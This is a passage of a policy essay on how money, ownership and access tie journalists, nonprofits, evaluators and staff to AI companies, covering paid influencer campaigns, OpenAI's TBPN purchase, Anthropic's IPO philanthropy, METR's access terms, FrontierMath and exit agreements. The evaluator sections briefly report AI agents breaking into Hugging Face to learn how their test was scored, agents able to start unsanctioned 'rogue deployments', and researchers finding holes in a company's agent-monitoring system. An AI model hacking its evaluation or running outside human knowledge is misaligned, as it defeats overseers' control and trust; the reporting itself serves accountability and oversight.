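Political groups also pay people to promote opinions about AI policy. Build American AI is a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, a political fundraising committee that supports the AI industry. It had about $50 million in cash in August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). WIRED investigated its payments to creators, and the Russian outlet The Insider summarised the findings in *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*. Marketing agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's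 progress in technology as a threat to Americans. They suggested wording in which the creator has "just learned" that China is trying to overtake the United States and worries about her children's data. In an earlier phase, a lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million followers labelled her post as an advertisement without naming the advertiser. She had added Build American AI's name by the time The Insider checked.

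OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate relationship with either group and had given them no money. Leading the Future says it has the support of leaders at OpenAI and other companies. Both statements can be true, because executives can give their own money while their employer gives none. To find out who paid for a video, a viewer would have to trace the money from the creator to an agency, then to a nonprofit and finally to its donors.

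Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* alleges a wider campaign, in which more than 80 influencers on X "likely" took money to share articles. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts carried no disclosure. Model Republic infers most of these payments, and its publisher, the Midas Project, campaigns against AI companies' conduct, so the number is less reliable than WIRED's account of the offers. If the allegation is right, industry money has funded both alarm about China and arguments for selling it chips.

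### Licences, lawsuits and grants

A content licence lets an AI company use a publisher's articles to train its models or answer users' questions. OpenAI (2025) announced a licence with Guardian Media Group under which ChatGPT would show extended summaries of Guardian journalism, with attribution and links. The Guardian would also adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version, across the company. The announcement gave no price. Many publishers add a line about such a deal to their articles on the AI company, but readers rarely learn what the deal is worth or when it ends.

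A licence probably puts less pressure on editors than advertising does, because an advertiser can leave at short notice over one article, while a licence usually runs for years at an agreed price. The pressure should be greatest when renewal is near, and at publishers that rely on the income. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times between $20 million and $25 million a year for a licence signed in 2025. That is a lot for a newsroom, but less than 1 per cent of the Times Company's revenue.

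Publishers that sue AI companies have an incentive to publish criticism of them. The Times spent $10.8 million in 2024 on its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which it accuses of using its articles without permission. A story that damages OpenAI's reputation might improve the Times's position in a settlement. But the Times also sells content to another AI company, so it is neither simply friendly nor simply hostile to the industry.

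AI companies also give newsrooms money without buying anything specific. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, estimates in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026) that OpenAI has distributed $25 million in cash to American newsrooms over the past few years, far more than Microsoft or Google. Two of the organisations that pass on the money are occasional clients of his. Tofel trusts editors to stay independent, and has often seen them do so, but warns that larger grants make it more tempting to go easy on the donor. He wants newsrooms to tell readers when an AI company has funded a project, even through an intermediary.

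Critics of the industry fund journalism too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms, and some of its money comes from the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI. In 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained to NBC about the funding but did not dispute the reporting, and that NBC then quietly added a disclosure. Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and people at several host newsrooms said their own editors supervise the fellows. Tani notes that fellows have written critically about Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters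 paid by a group with a position on the subject. OpenAI's complaint about disclosure was fair, because readers should have known about the connection from the start, but the complaint gave them no reason to think the story was false.

### OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

Ownership gives a company the most control. On 2 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN, a talk show about technology and business that John Coogan and Jordi Hays present live for three hours every weekday. The price was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that TBPN had made about $5 million from advertising in 2025 and was on track to exceed $30 million in 2026. Google's Gemini division was among its sponsors. OpenAI decided to close the advertising business, so it was not buying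 the show for its revenue.

OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement explicitly protected this independence. OpenAI also placed the show under Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, and said the team would help with OpenAI's marketing outside the show. Hays described the change as "moving from commentary to real impact" in how people use and understand AI. In November 2026, Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026) still listed OpenAI as the owner and Lehane as the executive in charge.

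The Decoder argued that these promises contradict each other, because OpenAI pays the hosts, decides whom they report to and can replace them. Lehane told Semafor that the more people recognised the show as independent, the more effective it would be. In a newsletter quoted in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN*, OpenAI pointed out that large companies have long owned news organisations, including NBC and Bloomberg News. A commentary in Fortune (2026) went further and called ownership irrelevant if the owner is committed to editorial quality and employs people who know how to run a media business.

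Lehane is right that OpenAI would lose something if viewers came to see TBPN as an advertisement. That gives it a reason to tolerate jokes about itself and some criticism, but not an investigation that could delay a product or bring in a regulator. The comparison with other owners is not very reassuring either. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI, Supposedly Tightening Its Focus on Its Core Products* (2026) sarcastically compared the promise with The Washington Post's independence under Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. In 2025 Bezos openly told the Post's opinion section to support personal liberties and free markets.

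The promise may matter less than it seems, because TBPN was not a critical show before the purchase. Its hosts bang a gong to celebrate funding rounds, and Martin Peers of The Information called the promise "irrelevant" for that reason, according to Memorandum. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also invested in Coogan's first company. So if TBPN stays friendly to OpenAI, the purchase may not be the cause. A change in how the show treats OpenAI's competitors would be stronger evidence of the purchase's influence. Competitors' executives may now decline to appear, and hosts who also work on OpenAI's marketing may find it awkward to praise a better product from Google.

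OpenAI's positions on TBPN and Tarbell are hard to reconcile. It asks the public to trust a promise of editorial independence at a show it owns, but it complained about a Tarbell fellow whose funder had no authority over NBC's editors.

### Access and personal ties

Companies can also reward outlets with interviews, private briefings and early use of new models. These cost a company little, but outlets value them because their competitors want them too. A reviewer who gets a model a week early can publish on the day of release, while one without access starts a week behind. The company decides who gets access next time, and does not have to explain why it left someone out. Reporters who rely on staff sources and documents have less to lose than interviewers, whose shows depend on executives agreeing to appear.

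Access can also cause disputes within an outlet. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, has a podcast about AI on which he has interviewed Altman. Staff complained that his bookings undercut the newsroom's own efforts, according to a Semafor report quoted in Owens's *The Atlantic’s CEO enters his influencer era*. The podcast's sponsorship income goes to The Atlantic. Owens finds the arrangement harmless, because Thompson makes clear that he works separately from the newsroom and says he has no influence over it. That answers the worry that he might interfere with the magazine's articles, but an AI executive can still reach the magazine's audience by talking to its chief executive instead of its reporters.

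Personal ties are harder to judge. Newton tells listeners that his fiancé works at Anthropic. McBride thinks the hosts disclose enough for listeners to make up their own minds, though she notes that NPR has held its own staff to a different standard. Listeners who know about the engagement can watch for leniency towards Anthropic, but they cannot tell whether Newton has been lenient, or harsher than he would otherwise be to avoid seeming lenient. These ties are common enough to limit who can comment on them. When Tani asked a media ethics expert about the Tarbell fellowships, the expert declined to answer because of a tie to one of the organisations involved.

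### What US disclosure rules miss

The Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how the law against deceptive advertising applies to endorsements. An endorser must disclose any material connection with the seller, which is one that people would not expect and that could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. Examples include payment, free products, employment and family ties. The disclosure must be hard to miss and easy to understand. A creator whom Microsoft pays to recommend Copilot therefore has to disclose the payment, and a TBPN host who recommends ChatGPT on air would have to disclose the connection with OpenAI.

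The Guides cover the promotion of products and services, so they do not clearly apply to a paid video about competition with China. Election rules require labels on some political advertising, but they mainly cover messages about candidates, and such a video need not mention one. Even when a creator labels a political message as an "ad", viewers learn much less than they would from the same label on a product endorsement, such as one for Copilot, where they can guess who paid.

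Ordinary journalism also falls outside the Guides. A newspaper reporting on an AI company does not have to mention that the company advertises with it, and an interviewer does not have to reveal that she dropped a difficult question. Outlets mostly set their own policies on licences, grants and access. Radio and television stations must identify the sponsors of paid material, but that rule does not cover podcasts. *Machine Gods* will not have to meet broadcasting standards until NPR's member stations begin to air it in 2027.

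### Evidence from other industries

No published study seems to have tested whether sponsorship, licences or ownership by AI companies changes how outlets cover them. Economists have run similar tests elsewhere.

*Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz, 2006) compared the mutual funds that five American publications recommended with what fund companies had spent on advertising in each. It controlled for the funds' characteristics, earlier mentions and each company's total advertising spending. The last control matters because a company with good funds may both advertise widely and deserve more recommendations. Companies that had advertised in one of three personal finance magazines got more recommendations from that magazine, but the study found no such relationship at The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal, which relied less on fund advertising. The bias seems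 to have cost readers little, because the funds that the magazines would otherwise have recommended did about as well.

*Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante and colleagues, 2021) examined how American newspapers covered car safety recalls, which are bad news for manufacturers much as criticism is for AI companies. Readers want to hear about recalls and manufacturers would prefer that they didn't, so the researchers could separate the influence of advertisers from that of readers. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years, and the difference was larger for more serious recalls. Competition from other newspapers reduced the bias, while competition from online platforms for advertising increased it.

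*Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (DellaVigna and Hermle, 2017) tested whether outlets owned by News Corp and Time Warner gave better reviews to films from their owners' studios. It found no bias, and could rule out an effect as small as one extra star, on a four-star scale, for every 13 films. The paper attributes this result to the outlets' concern for their reputations. But bias is easier to detect in a film review, which anyone can compare with dozens of others, than in a question that TBPN's hosts never ask Altman.

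These studies suggest that AI money is most likely to affect specialist newsletters and podcasts, which have few other sources of income, and less likely to affect large newspapers. They cannot show how big the effect would be. Researchers could test for an effect by comparing each publisher's coverage of OpenAI before and after the publisher signed a licence, using publishers that signed later as a control.

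### Tied outlets that published damaging stories

Financial ties do not always prevent damaging coverage. In October 2025, five months after announcing its licence with Amazon, The New York Times reported from internal documents that Amazon expected to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people by using robots. Amazon replied that the documents gave an incomplete picture. The following month, nine months into its licence with OpenAI, The Guardian reported that ChatGPT had given dangerous advice to a psychiatrist and a psychologist posing as mentally ill users. In a smaller example, NPR published McBride's column criticising a show that its executives considered a commercial success.

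These cases show that a licence does not guarantee silence. They are weaker evidence that financial ties have no effect, because an exclusive story about Amazon's hiring plans brings a newspaper readers and prestige, so it is among the last stories an editor would drop. Any influence would be more likely to show in marginal decisions, which the public almost never hears about, such as whether to spend a month checking an uncertain tip about a licensing partner.

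## Nonprofits and evaluators that depend on AI companies' wealth or access

Nonprofits that study or test AI models depend mainly on donations, and many of their likely donors own shares in the companies these nonprofits examine. Evaluators also need those companies' permission to see unreleased models and internal records. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies, but much of its work would stop if they denied it that access.

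### The money from Anthropic's shares

Anthropic is the largest source of this new wealth. Its initial public offering in November 2026 valued it at more than $1.4 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cited a Forbes estimate from early 2026 that each co-founder owned about 1.8 per cent of the company, which made each pledge worth about $5.4 billion. At the offering's valuation, the same stake would make each pledge worth about $20 billion, although fundraising between the estimate and the offering has probably reduced the co-founders' stakes.

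About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme in which the company matches shares they pledge to charity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund*. The company gives three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each pledged by a newer employee. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch, puts the staff pledges at about $23 billion and the company's contribution at about $53 billion.

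Anthropic has also put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $80 billion soon after the listing, into a Public Benefit Fund inside the company. The fund's first commitment is $200 million for research on how AI affects workers, but Anthropic says it may also make large donations to nonprofits.

Anthropic says that roughly 20 per cent of its shares will go to the public good. The fund accounts for 5 percentage points of that, and the staff pledges and match for nearly 5 more. The seven founders would supply the other 10 if Forbes' estimate still holds, so about half of the promised money depends on them. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, in The Straits Times, describes how they will also keep control of the company, through a single share that they direct by majority vote and that carries 50.1 per cent of the voting power over key matters. They could therefore give away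 most of their wealth and still run the company that the recipients evaluate.

Much of this money has yet to arrive. Employees other than the founders could sell only 10 per cent of their holdings on the first trading day, and up to another 35 per cent after the fiscal 2026 results, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). The share price may fall, and donors may change their minds. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, has fiercely criticised effective altruism, the movement many of these donors belong to. But he told Transformer that he expects Anthropic's staff to mostly keep their promises.

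### How the money reaches safety organisations

Some of the shares will pass through donor-advised funds. A donor permanently gives shares to the fund, takes the tax deduction right away, and recommends grants later. US law sets no deadline for the grants, and a recipient may see only the fund's name, not the donor's.

The donor can recommend a particular nonprofit or leave the choice to a grantmaker. Coefficient Giving, the biggest grantmaker in AI safety, was formerly called Open Philanthropy and began by giving away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It now runs funds that other wealthy donors can join, and invites donations from people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation offer similar services.

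An engineer at Anthropic might recommend a gift to a pooled AI safety fund, whose manager then makes a grant to an evaluator. The engineer did not pick the evaluator and has little power over it. But the evaluator's list of donors will name only the fund, so the public cannot see that some of the money came from Anthropic shares.

A lot of the money will go to causes unrelated to AI. Effective altruists try to do the most good per dollar, and Transformer expects many to support malaria prevention. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare and Other Obscure Causes* that charities were talking to potential donors at Anthropic and OpenAI before either company listed its shares. Some of the money will go into politics, where Anthropic itself has given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation.

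Anthropic also supports nonprofits directly. Through its Claude Corps programme, it promised each of at least 400 organisations a $10,000 grant, free use of its Claude models and a worker paid by Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The grants total about $4 million, which is trivial for Anthropic, but the programme will give 400 organisations a reason to think well of the company.

### Why dependence could weaken criticism

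Donors' money can influence a nonprofit even if they never threaten to withdraw it. A nonprofit that gets half its income from Anthropic shareholders could publish a report that embarrasses the company, and the donors might well keep giving. But if it campaigned for a law to halt the company's training runs, it would be asking its donors to fund work that would reduce their own wealth, and its director would have to work out how many staff she could keep if they declined. This dependence makes the nonprofit less able to oppose Anthropic, even if Anthropic's current behavior gives it no reason to.

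Donors fund groups whose approach they share, and this could affect criticism more than groups' fear of losing money does, as it can in academic research. Transformer expects the money to favour evaluators, technical researchers and groups that design moderate policies, and expects little of it to reach PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful models. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal alone doesn't prove that, because a grantmaker could also have refused if it thought PauseAI's campaign was ineffective.

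Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy in February 2026, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees are socially close to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit that depended on their donations might still formally meet the policy's condition, since it would own no Anthropic shares.

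Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that 598 employees besides the founders would each hold at least $100 million in Anthropic equity after the listing. With so many potential donors, who are likely to have different opinions, a nonprofit that offended one could ask another. Having many donors offers less protection against their shared financial interest, because all 598 would lose money if regulation cut Anthropic's share price. That shared interest should weaken as they sell their shares and invest elsewhere.

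The Public Benefit Fund has no such prospect of becoming independent of the company. Its stake increases by two percentage points each time Anthropic's valuation passes certain thresholds, the first at about $124.50 a share. At that price the extra shares would be worth roughly $40 billion. Any nonprofit hoping for a grant from the fund would have a small reason to want Anthropic to reach that threshold.

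Defenders can also point out that organisations in this network already criticise Anthropic. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder and hopes to attract Anthropic's wealthy staff as donors. Transformer still published Elmore's accusation against Coefficient and a warning that Anthropic's money could spread one worldview through the organisations meant to watch it. This is good evidence that such funding does not always silence people. But Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center, refuses donations from frontier developers and their employees, so it has less to lose than a nonprofit that accepts them.

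The most practical reply is that few others will fund this work. In 2025 Coefficient itself complained that too much of the philanthropic money for AI safety came from it, and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. If Anthropic's staff gave nothing, some useful work would not happen. These employees also understand the technology better than most philanthropists, which is why Wenar would like them to spend money on improving their own industry.

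This reply applies more to small groups than to famous ones. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 while refusing money from AI companies and their staff. A new research group with three employees probably could not do the same.

### Which organisations take company money

METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It does use a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. This is a financial tie, though METR would have little use for the access if it were not testing the models. It also earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office.

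Some of METR's money may still be indirectly connected to Anthropic. Its donors include Astralis and Longview's pooled funds, both of which Transformer expects to receive gifts from Anthropic's employees. METR's rule does not clearly cover a gift to a pool whose manager later chooses to fund METR. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the wealth of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who founded another METR donor, Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round. These links are much weaker than a payment from Anthropic, and METR's policy is unusually strict for its field.

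Other organisations are less strict. According to Transformer, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the progress of AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, three other safety nonprofits, had published no policy on donations from frontier developers' staff. Unlike many nonprofits, Epoch publishes the dates and amounts of its funding, which show that it relies on Coefficient. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $34.6 million from Coefficient between March 2025 and October 2026, including one grant of $22.7 million.

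### What evaluators need from developers

An evaluator that tests only a released product can learn how it behaves for customers, but little about the models a company uses internally or whether the company would notice if one of them misbehaved. To investigate those, the evaluator needs access to the unreleased models, preferably with their safeguards switched off, and to their raw chains of thought, the text in which they reason before answering. It also needs incident logs, information about how the company supervises its models, and employees willing to explain the logs and the supervision. When METR, then called ARC Evals, examined GPT-4 before its release in 2023, it didn't have the final version and couldn't train the model further, so it could not rule out that the finished model would be more capable.

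AI developers decide whether to give evaluators access, and they may want a say over what the evaluators publish. Some secrecy is justified, such as withholding the details of an unfixed flaw, but a developer that can delete those details might also delete an embarrassing judgement.

METR's publication terms have improved since 2025. That year, OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before it came out. METR's Lucas Sato said the review had led to the removal of details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said the removals had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report that was not formal oversight. In another 2025 project, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted internal review, sample test data and evidence behind an earlier safety decision, but METR could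 not publish Anthropic's answers to its own checklist.

In February and March 2026, METR tried a more ambitious arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote each company a private report, agreed with the company on which secrets METR could disclose, and then wrote a public report that the companies had no right to veto. That report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down.

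METR was unusually frank about the report's limits. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved its information for publication, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR announced a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a specific note. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

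A careful evaluator might have left out a weak and marginal claim anyway. The missing comparisons are a bigger loss, because a legislator or a prospective employee may want to know which company is doing worst. METR stands by its conclusions, which are unflattering to the companies. The report is therefore stronger evidence that dependence affects how an evaluator presents its findings and which details it includes than that dependence changes the main findings.

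### Three ways to let evaluators in

Since the summer of 2026, companies have let METR's staff work inside their offices. In August METR investigated the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently mainly to find out how their test was scored. This information was damaging, and outsiders could not have gathered it themselves. But OpenAI had already admitted the incident, and METR's staff had six days in its offices. Such an inquiry can establish what happened in a known incident, but it is unlikely to discover one that the company has concealed or missed.

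OpenAI's later pilot was designed to find faults before they caused an incident. An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as a METR employee had done in a similar test at Anthropic in March. A developer can reasonably ask evaluators not to publish the details of a vulnerability until it is fixed, because an attacker or a misbehaving agent might use them. But if the details are never published, readers can't tell whether the faults were serious.

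Anthropic went furthest in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can also tell the public what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. This is a large improvement on the spring pilot, because an unreasonable redaction would now expose Anthropic to public criticism.

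No other evaluator had these terms at the time. Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators. Those on the lowest level, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need its permission to publish. Those on the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic decides each evaluator's level, so an evaluator hoping to move up has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

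Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could not audit a frontier developer. He said they would miss things because they would have to read a huge number of documents while also running their own tests. He is surely right that they can't examine everything, since Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September. But an employee considering hiding a bad test result would not know which documents the six would read, so their presence could discourage concealment even in work they never examine.

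Evaluators can see only what a company's staff will show them. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to speak to METR as they would to colleagues. The people OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 included some who had worked with METR, which may make other staff more cautious.

Anthropic is also building up a commercial evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. In September it announced a partnership with the firm and said that both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. This could solve the shortage of evaluators, since Accenture can hire far more people than METR. But Accenture's engineers are also among the first students in a $100 million Anthropic training programme, so the firm has other business with the company it will evaluate. Like METR, Accenture would depend on Anthropic for access, but it would also have commercial reasons to avoid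 offending the company.

Voluntary access also gives an uneven picture of the industry. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and none devoted to xAI. A company that lets evaluators in receives more published criticism than one that keeps them out, and could look worse as a result. If customers and governments conclude that it is worse, other developers will learn to refuse access.

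If METR loses its access to a company's systems, it can still test released models and publish what it already has permission to disclose. Whistleblower laws written for employees may not protect its staff if they reveal more. METR could no longer examine the unreleased models and internal systems that it considers most important. The company would lose a source of reassurance, but could look for a friendlier evaluator.

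### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

An undisclosed contract can damage trust in a test even if nobody has cheated, as happened with Epoch. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a set of new, extremely difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the problems and owned them, but its contract prevented Epoch from disclosing this until about 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent.

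Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems then learned that they had been working for OpenAI. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and that Epoch was preparing another set that OpenAI could not see. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had been treating o3's score as the result of an independent test.

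In January 2025 Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about OpenAI's involvement, and promised that in future they would know from the start who was paying and who could see their work. In April it tested the public version of o3 on the benchmark, which OpenAI had paid for, and reported a score of about 10 per cent. The result was awkward for OpenAI, which had reported a far higher figure, though Epoch suggested innocent explanations, such as differences in computing power and in the set of problems.

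Epoch continued to take money from AI companies but disclosed more about it. It has also found other support, including $70,000 from Coefficient for FrontierMath in March 2025. Disclosure repaired much of the damage because the main complaint had been about secrecy, but OpenAI still knew the original problems.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A nonprofit that takes no company money and needs no access can still face legal pressure. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. It did so as part of its defence against Elon Musk, who was suing to stop the company from restructuring as a more conventional business. These subpoenas were the legal threats in the NBC News story by a Tarbell fellow.

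Nathan Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time staff. In October 2025 he wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. It demanded his private messages about SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that Encode had supported, including those to legislators and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project, another critic, said OpenAI had asked for its communications with journalists and congressional offices about OpenAI's restructuring.

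Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a court brief supporting Musk's side. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was co-ordinating with Musk, and Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode denied that Musk had funded it. The question about funding was fair, and critics ask much the same of people who take money from OpenAI. But OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without requesting messages about a state law that was not at issue in the case.

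Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected to the subpoenas. He wrote that he might be risking his career, that the affair "doesn't seem great", and that OpenAI should not become a frightening power. OpenAI did not fire him. The subpoenas did not silence Calvin, and his account brought Encode more attention than most of its policy work. But a group with three employees has to pay a lawyer or spend staff time to answer a subpoena, and people who had been writing to it in confidence might stop.

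### Which safeguards would help most

Pooled funding puts a grantmaker between donors and nonprofits, so a single donor cannot easily punish a nonprofit for a report. It works best if some donors are from outside the industry, because a pool funded entirely by Anthropic's staff would still depend on Anthropic's share price. Pools that hide their donors also make financial ties harder to trace, but a pool could publish the share of its money that comes from each company's employees without naming anyone.

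Fixed terms for funding and access would make it easier for nonprofits and evaluators to criticize AI companies. A nonprofit with a guaranteed five-year grant can publish an unwelcome report in its second year without worrying about next month's salaries, although it will still think about renewal in the fifth. An evaluator guaranteed a year of access to a company would have similar protection. METR's spring pilot instead let companies withdraw without announcing it. Requiring companies to announce a withdrawal would be an improvement even without a fixed term, because leaving after a bad result would then look suspicious.

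The right to publish without approval matters most for evaluators, since an independent opinion does little good if the company can suppress it. METR's October terms with Anthropic are the best model so far because they narrow the permitted redactions and let METR complain about them. But Anthropic can still decline to renew the arrangement.

Having people with a personal tie recuse themselves from a decision costs little money, but it is hard to do in such a small field. Karnofsky, for example, co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A grantmaker or evaluator that excluded everyone with a friend, former colleague or spouse at a frontier developer would lose many of its most knowledgeable people. Excluding only those who own shares in the company concerned or have recently worked there, and disclosing other ties, would be more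 practical.

Published contracts would make the remaining safeguards easier to check. If Epoch had been free to publish its FrontierMath contract, the mathematicians could have decided whether to work for OpenAI, and readers would have known who had seen the answers. Prices and security details can be left out of a published contract, as long as it still shows what each party may delete, who can end the arrangement, and what the evaluator may say afterwards.

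None of these measures obliges a developer to admit an evaluator. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, but a bank cannot remove its inspectors. The main US regulator of national banks is funded by fees that the banks must pay even after a critical report. A government could fund AI evaluators with a similar compulsory charge on developers and choose the evaluators itself, so that developers would still pay but would no longer decide which evaluators received money or access.

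## Equity, exit agreements and secrecy rules for staff

Employees depend on an AI company even more directly than evaluators do, because it pays them largely in shares and can restrict the sale of those shares for years. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. That was about 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before each went public.

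### From grant to cash

The company grants an employee options or restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so someone who can pay $10 for a share worth $50 would make $40 before tax. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee meets certain conditions, such as staying for a set time. The company also decides the size of her later grants, and can give a critic less without explaining why.

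She then earns the grant gradually, which is called vesting. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* gives an example of a 20,000-share grant on a schedule common among technology companies, though not necessarily OpenAI's. An employee who leaves after 11 months gets nothing. If she leaves after a year, she keeps 5,000 shares, and after two years she keeps 10,000. If the company dismisses her at two years, she loses the other 10,000.

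OpenAI has dropped its six-month cliff, the wait before an employee's first shares vest, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. OpenAI was competing with Meta for staff at the time, so it probably did this to attract recruits, but the change also means new employees have less to lose by objecting in their first months.

Vested shares in a private company are still hard to sell. The owner usually has to wait for a tender offer, in which the company or investors it has approved buy shares at a set price. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) described OpenAI's first three tender offers, held between 2021 and early 2024. In at least two of them, current staff could sell up to $10 million of shares each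 and former staff only $2 million, usually months later. Former staff who had joined a competitor had to sell separately because, OpenAI said, the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same tender, including details of unannounced deals with Microsoft.

A stock market listing takes away much of this control, because shareholders can then sell to anyone. Insiders must first wait out a lock-up, a period in which they have agreed not to sell. Anthropic's lock-up has the same early release dates for current and former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, so a critic would not have to wait longer for having left. The seven founders must hold most of their shares for up to a year.

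Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that once most Anthropic staff have used the early chances to sell, they must sell through trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must wait 60 days between making a plan and the first sale. The plans reduce the risk of insider trading and let executives discuss sensitive matters more freely with staff. They also prevent an employee who decides to criticise the company from quickly selling her shares first.

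An employee's wealth depends on the share price until she sells her shares. Anthropic's shares closed 17.1 per cent above their $83 issue price on the first day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. An employee with 100,000 shares would have gained about $1.4 million on paper that day. OpenAI's staff still depend on tender offers to sell their shares, because Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026.

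### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company. Vox's reporter, Kelsey Piper, wrote in a passage quoted by the blogger Willison that even acknowledging the agreement would breach it. Outsiders therefore could not know that a former employee's silence might be required by contract.

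Staff who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, and most people signed. OpenAI's termination letter gave them 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their equity, and in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. In return for signing, OpenAI offered only the equity that they had already earned. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

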